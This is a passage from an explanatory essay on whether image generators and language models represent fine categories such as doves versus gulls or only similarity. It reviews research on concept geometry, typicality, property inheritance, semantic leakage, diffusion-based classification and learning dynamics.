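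On the *coarse view*, models learn real categories, but only broad ones. Khurana and colleagues take this view, describing generators as organised around "bird" and "fish" instead of species. Such a model would encode that a dove has wings and a beak, but not what kind of beak it has.

On the *route view*, the network contains the fine distinctions but doesn't use them when it turns a prompt into a picture. The prompt may be too short, the denoiser may use the embedding poorly, or guidance may amplify whiteness more than the shape of the bill.

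| | Similarity view | Coarse view | Route view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture for "dove" | A close neighbour or a blend | Another bird, or a bird of no particular kind | Any of these, but a better prompt or connection corrects it |
| Photographs of doves and gulls | Harder to tell apart the more alike they look | Recognised as birds, poorly sorted into kinds | Sorted correctly |
| A newly described dove | Has the properties of whatever it resembles | Has the properties of birds in general | Has the properties of doves |
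| A very white gull | Counts as more dove-like | Counts as a bird | Counts as a gull |

Different views could be right about different parts of one system. For example, a text encoder could distinguish doves from gulls while the denoiser has learned only how to draw a generic bird.

### The geometry of "animal" and "bird"

A language model chooses its next word by comparing a vector (a list of numbers) for the text so far with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts such as "animal" among the word vectors of two open models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

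They required that adding the "animal" vector to the text's vector make animal words more likely without making birds more likely relative to mammals. They proved that if such vectors exist, the "animal" vector must be at right angles to the vector that turns "animal" into "bird".

In a small invented example, "animal" is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). "Bird" keeps that component and adds its own, giving (1, 1, 0, 0). "Dove" adds another, giving (1, 1, 1, 0), and "gull" adds a different one, giving (1, 1, 0, 1). Dove and gull share two of their three components, so their cosine similarity is 2/3. If they shared nine of ten, it would be 0.9. Doves and gulls would therefore be close together even in a perfect hierarchy, so their closeness in a real model isn't evidence that the model lacks categories.

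Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members of most noun concepts scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

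They also calculated the effect of adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". On average, this multiplied the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170 and barely changed the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word. For individual pairs of reptile and mammal words, the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of about three. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on the model's behaviour, because at the final layer the change follows directly from the word vectors and is the same for every text.

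*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the result. It reports that the same code found similar right angles with nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with untrained word vectors. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma-2B, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so right angles are easy to find.

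Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments had too few controls, and added some. The right angles disappeared when a randomly chosen parent concept replaced the real one. The researchers also estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the words used for "bird" were no longer automatically among those used for "animal". The shuffled vectors then gave a cosine of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. These results answer the objection about right angles well, but the reply does less to address the critics' other finding, that random categories form the same corner-like shapes as sibling kinds.

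In a newer challenge, Nava and Wyart (2026) accept the geometry but question what it means. Their paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, shows that the geometry can arise from how often words appear near each other. They found that words closer together in WordNet also tend to occur together more often, and derived the geometry mathematically from that pattern.

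Suppose the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each have a score of 1 with themselves. "Bird" and "fish" have a score of 0.4 with each other, as do "flower" and "tree", and each animal has a score of 0.1 with each plant. The split between animals and plants then has a strength of 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2, and the split between bird and fish has a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If two words in the same category appear in almost the same contexts and have a score of 0.9, the split between them has a strength of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Word2vec, an early method for making word embeddings, keeps only the strongest splits, so it could preserve the category "bird" but lose the difference between two birds.

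Nava and Wyart found this order, from broad splits to fine ones, in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma-2B. When they applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built only from their own co-occurrence formula, they again found near-right angles. Co-occurrence could therefore produce this geometry without any special mechanism for categories. A model could still use the geometry as a set of categories, regardless of how it arose.

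None of this evidence covers categories as narrow as doves and gulls. Park and colleagues tested only concepts with at least 50 vocabulary words, and "dove" would hardly have that many. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their method also can't handle names longer than one token (the unit of text a model reads) and covers only the final layer. The paper studies the intermediate layers, using cases such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player. According to Nava and Wyart, it found that a simple transformation can predict the broader concept from the narrower one in those layers too, so the hierarchy isn't confined to the last step of choosing a word.

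### Human boundaries without human typicality

People consider some members of a category better examples of it than others, a difference called *typicality*. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example each item was of its category, and they rated the robin as a typical bird. If models store only similarity, one might expect them to reproduce these ratings well, since a typical bird resembles many other birds.

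In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues tested more than 40 language models on Rosch's ratings and those of the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The ratings covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models ranged from 300 million to 72 billion parameters and included CLIP's text encoders. The study excluded GPT-5 and Claude because the test needs access to a model's embeddings.

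The researchers sorted the items' embeddings into as many groups as people use, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.45 for the models' word embeddings before any context is added, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

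The models did much worse on typicality. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the members of a category in the same order as people did, from most to least typical. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2.

The models matched people's category boundaries better than the gradations inside them, but this is weaker evidence for the coarse view than it appears, because the sorting method always produces separate groups, even from data that vary smoothly. Word2vec and GloVe, which learn only from which words appear near each other, also scored about as well as modern language models. Similarity alone could be enough to separate furniture from birds, and the test would count grouping a dove with a gull as correct.

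A model's embeddings can also give a different impression from its answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a member of a category in one word, and compared their answers with human norms for 20 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, but only 31% of people's first responses. For a fruit, "orange" made up 14% of people's first responses, but only 3 of 828 model answers. Occupations were an exception, as "doctor" made up about a third of responses from both. People and models were not tested in matched conditions.

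Together, the two studies suggest that a model can strongly favour one member of each category without matching people's judgements of how typical the other members are. An image generator with the same bias would draw the same type of dove repeatedly. Its pictures would leave out many real doves, but the bias wouldn't make it draw a gull instead of a dove.

### Do new members inherit the properties of their kind?

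If a model learns that a wug is a dove, it should be able to conclude that a wug has feathers. That conclusion uses category membership, because the model has no examples of wugs to compare with other things.

Kanishka Misra and colleagues tested this in 2023 with COMPS, a set of paired sentences about properties. The 22 language models they tested could easily identify which of two very different concepts had a property, but had more difficulty with closely related concepts. When the text said that something with a made-up name "is a" member of a familiar kind, the models often seemed to give it that kind's properties. Many failed when the text also contained distracting information, and some fell below chance. A model that followed the "is a" statement wouldn't be misled by another animal mentioned nearby, so these results fit the similarity view better than either of the others. However,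 the models are now several generations old.

More recent evidence on how models connect properties to kinds comes from generics, sentences that describe a kind without saying how many of its members they apply to. Most people accept "Ducks lay eggs", although no male duck lays one. "Cars have radios" describes most cars, but a radio has little to do with being a car. A model that tracked only frequency would treat having a radio as more characteristic of cars than laying eggs is of ducks.

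*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had twelve models rate how characteristic such properties are. All twelve gave higher ratings to the types of property that people consider part of being a given kind of thing, and nine models' full rankings followed human ratings. Seven still rated properties like egg-laying above properties like radios after the analysis adjusted for each model's estimate of how common the property was. The other five, including OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two Llama models, showed no significant difference.

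The results for those seven models are among the better evidence that a language model can learn more than how often things occur together, but they don't show how it does so. People write that ducks lay eggs, and a model could learn to repeat this without using it to reason about an unfamiliar duck.

In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether models apply such knowledge flexibly. They tested ten sizes of Pythia, an older open model, and two of OLMo 3 on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". For each pair, they measured how likely each model was to continue a phrase with the feature. "Fast" should be about as likely after "red airplanes are" as after "airplanes are". It should be more likely for airplanes with strong engines and less likely for airplanes with broken ones.

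The test compares two phrases at a time, so chance is 50%. The smallest Pythia model scored the feature higher in the strengthening context 81.9% of the time. The rate fell to 51.3% for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 49.7% for the largest OLMo 3 model. Larger models did better on the plain statement, but mentioning a strong engine no longer made "fast" more likely.

In the comparison with irrelevant details, the pass rate rose from 71.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 95.5% for two of the larger ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model passes if the feature scores at least about as high for "airplanes" as for "red airplanes". It would pass even if it associated "fast" with "airplanes" but not with "red airplanes". Mun and colleagues suspect something similar, since the larger models increasingly scored the plain statement above its specific versions.

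They then trained a small model from scratch on stories about two invented groups, one of which, the "pezzdens", was fast, so that they could control how the stories expressed the connection. Repeating the plain statement that pezzdens are fast made the model less flexible, while a mixture of examples, exceptions and explanations made it more flexible. If image generators learn similarly, a million captions that pair "dove" with white birds would strengthen one association, while captions about grey doves, brown doves and white gulls would teach the model more about what makes a bird a dove.

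### Yellow and the school bus

Associations between concepts can affect a language model's output even when they are irrelevant to the task. Hila Gonen and colleagues named this *semantic leakage* in a 2024 paper, "Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?" If a model is told that a man likes yellow and has to complete a sentence about his job, it becomes more likely to make him a school bus driver, although the colours people like have almost nothing to do with their work. The researchers found significant leakage in 13 leading models of the time.

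The same models could surely have answered correctly if asked whether a colour is an occupation. Leakage therefore shows that association can influence a model's answer even when the model has categories, not that it lacks them. The same effect seems to explain why Stable Diffusion, as described earlier, drew a black bear when the prompt asked for a green one. Even a model that clearly separates bird species internally might therefore draw a dove incorrectly, because whiteness could still affect the result.

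### Using a generator to recognise birds

The route view would gain support if image generators could recognise kinds that they draw badly. In 2023, Alexander Li and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can classify photographs without any further training. The method reuses the noise-prediction task from training:

1. Add a known amount of noise to the photograph.
2. Have the denoiser estimate the noise with "a photo of a dove" as the prompt, and measure the error.
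3. Repeat this with the same noise and the other candidate labels, such as "a photo of a gull".
4. Average the errors over many noise samples and choose the label with the lowest average.

In symbols, the chosen label is:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2\,\Big]$$

The terms are the same as in the training loss given earlier. A prompt that fits the photograph lowers the denoiser's error because it provides information about what the noise hides. If the prompt includes "dove", for example, the denoiser can predict a slender bill where the noise has hidden it.

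The differences between siblings are small because a dove and a gull share most of their outline and perhaps their colour. The program therefore needs many noise samples to find a difference that comes mainly from the bill and feet. With 1,000 labels and 100 samples for each, classifying one photograph would take 100,000 runs of the denoiser. Li and colleagues reported that the method worked well for a method of its type but still trailed the best models built for recognition.

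A generator that passes such a test can still draw the wrong bird. Suppose the prompt "dove" produces a dove 70% of the time and a gull 30%, while "gull" produces a gull 95% of the time and a dove 5%. A photograph of a dove is then 14 times as likely under "dove" as under "gull", and a photograph of a gull is about three times as likely under "gull" as under "dove", so the classifier chooses the right word for each. It could get every photograph right even though 30% of the drawings for "dove" are wrong.

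This is possible because classifying a photograph as a dove only requires "dove" to fit it better than other labels, such as "gull". To draw doves reliably, the generator must rarely produce a gull when prompted with "dove". The photograph also supplies the bill, which the generator has to produce from noise when it draws. Conversely, a generator could draw every dove correctly and still classify badly if "pigeon" were also a label, since both words can lead to the same bird.

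Good classification would therefore rule out only the most extreme form of the coarse view, in which the generator treats "dove" and "gull" as synonyms. The generator could still lack a full category for either bird.

Other results partly support the route view. In the TaxaAdapter tests, a new connection to the denoiser improved the match to species even with the original CLIP encoder, so that encoder's output already contained some useful information. Toker and colleagues chose animals for their study of rare concepts because the generators could draw uncommon species correctly, but not uncommon objects or celebrities. At least some narrow kinds evidently survive the whole route. But the failures on unfamiliar animals described earlier probably happened because the encoder never had the necessary information.

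Baryshnikov and Ryabinin also found that generators tended to do better on WordNet concepts whose "is a" relations the text encoder captured well, and on concepts that appeared more often in the training data. The link with frequency was stronger for the weaker generators. For rare birds, then, improving how information passes from the text encoder to the image generator can help only to the extent that the encoder has information about those birds.

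### Why broad distinctions come first

The coarse view may be a stage of learning rather than a permanent limit. A mathematical theory published in 2019 by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli predicts that simple neural networks learn broad distinctions between kinds of things before fine ones, as children seem to do.

A network could learn the properties of a dove, a gull, a salmon and a trout. The birds share wings, feathers and a beak, and the fish share fins, scales and gills. Each animal also has one property of its own, such as a slender bill for the dove and a hooked bill for the gull. Six shared properties distinguish the birds from the fish, while only two properties distinguish the dove from the gull.

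The theory gives each distinction a strength *s*, which depends on how many properties vary together. In this example it is √7, or about 2.65, for bird and fish, and 1 for dove and gull. If *a* is how much of a distinction the network has learned so far, then in a network with two layers:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

The factor *a* on the right makes early learning slow. Each layer learns from the other's signal, and both signals are weak at the start. Growth then builds on itself, and a stronger distinction grows faster. The table starts with *a* at 0.001 and uses arbitrary units of time. The last two columns show how strongly the network assigns each bill to the dove, from 0 to 1.

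| Time | Bird or fish learned | Dove or gull learned | Slender bill for the dove | Hooked bill for the dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 94% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At time 2, the network has learned that a dove is a bird, but it associates the dove almost equally with a slender bill and a hooked bill. An image generator in this state would draw a convincing bird with the wrong bill or one between the two types. A network with only one layer would learn both distinctions to the same percentage at the same time, so the delay in learning the bill comes from the layers having to learn together.

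The network takes longer to learn weaker distinctions. It would separate a dove from a gull long before it separated two dove species that differ only in a patch on the neck, and a species with few captioned photographs would take even longer. Training can end before the network learns these distinctions. In that case, more training on the right examples should help, which is a more hopeful prediction than the one that follows from the similarity view.

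The theory applies to linear networks, which are far simpler than Stable Diffusion, and its examples come labelled with the correct properties. Nava and Wyart note that it therefore doesn't cover models that learn from raw text. Their own result shows a similar order in how strong the splits are in a finished model, but not in when the model learned them. Shani and colleagues followed one language model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its categories formed quickly at first, and then the model reorganised where it processed meaning. That fits the theory, although they didn't compare broad categories with fine ones.

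### Human categories are graded too

People don't have perfectly sharp categories either. Rosch's participants agreed that some birds are better examples than others. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that membership itself can be uncertain, with a dress clearly an item of clothing and a Band-Aid much less so. If people's graded categories count as categories, it seems unfair to say that a model's don't.

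The objection is right about gradedness, but a low typicality rating can mean either that something is an unusual member of a category or that it isn't a member. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 447 as a worse example of an odd number than 3, though both are odd and everyone knows the rule. Rosch's data include a bat as a poor example of a bird, though a bat isn't a bird.

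A white gull photographed against the open sky can look more like the popular image of a dove than a brown mourning dove does. Someone who knows both birds will still call it a gull. Its color may make it easier to mistake for a dove, but it isn't partly a dove. Even the novices in Tanaka and Taylor's experiment usually rejected a wrong bird name.

Generators show little sign of this kind of exclusion. Khurana and colleagues build TaxaAdapter on models that place species by how similar they look. Its large gain in accuracy suggests that a generator can draw many birds correctly by using similarity, if it measures similarity finely enough. But TaxaAdapter also drew a bird for a made-up species name, whereas people with a field guide could say that no such species exists.

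People also let others decide where a category ends. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, argued in 1975 that he could still mean elms by the word "elm" because experts could tell the two apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, someone who has never looked closely at a dove's bill can ask for a dove, accept a picture of a gull, and agree that the picture was wrong once a birdwatcher explains why.

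The altered photograph from Brazil is an example of this deference. What experts found in the original settled the question, no matter how closely the altered version resembled a red-winged blackbird. In a model that stores only similarity, the altered picture would be just as close to "red-winged blackbird" after the experts' finding as before it. A model could also learn to defer, for example by checking a field guide before it draws, but it would have to follow the guide whenever the guide disagreed with its own associations.
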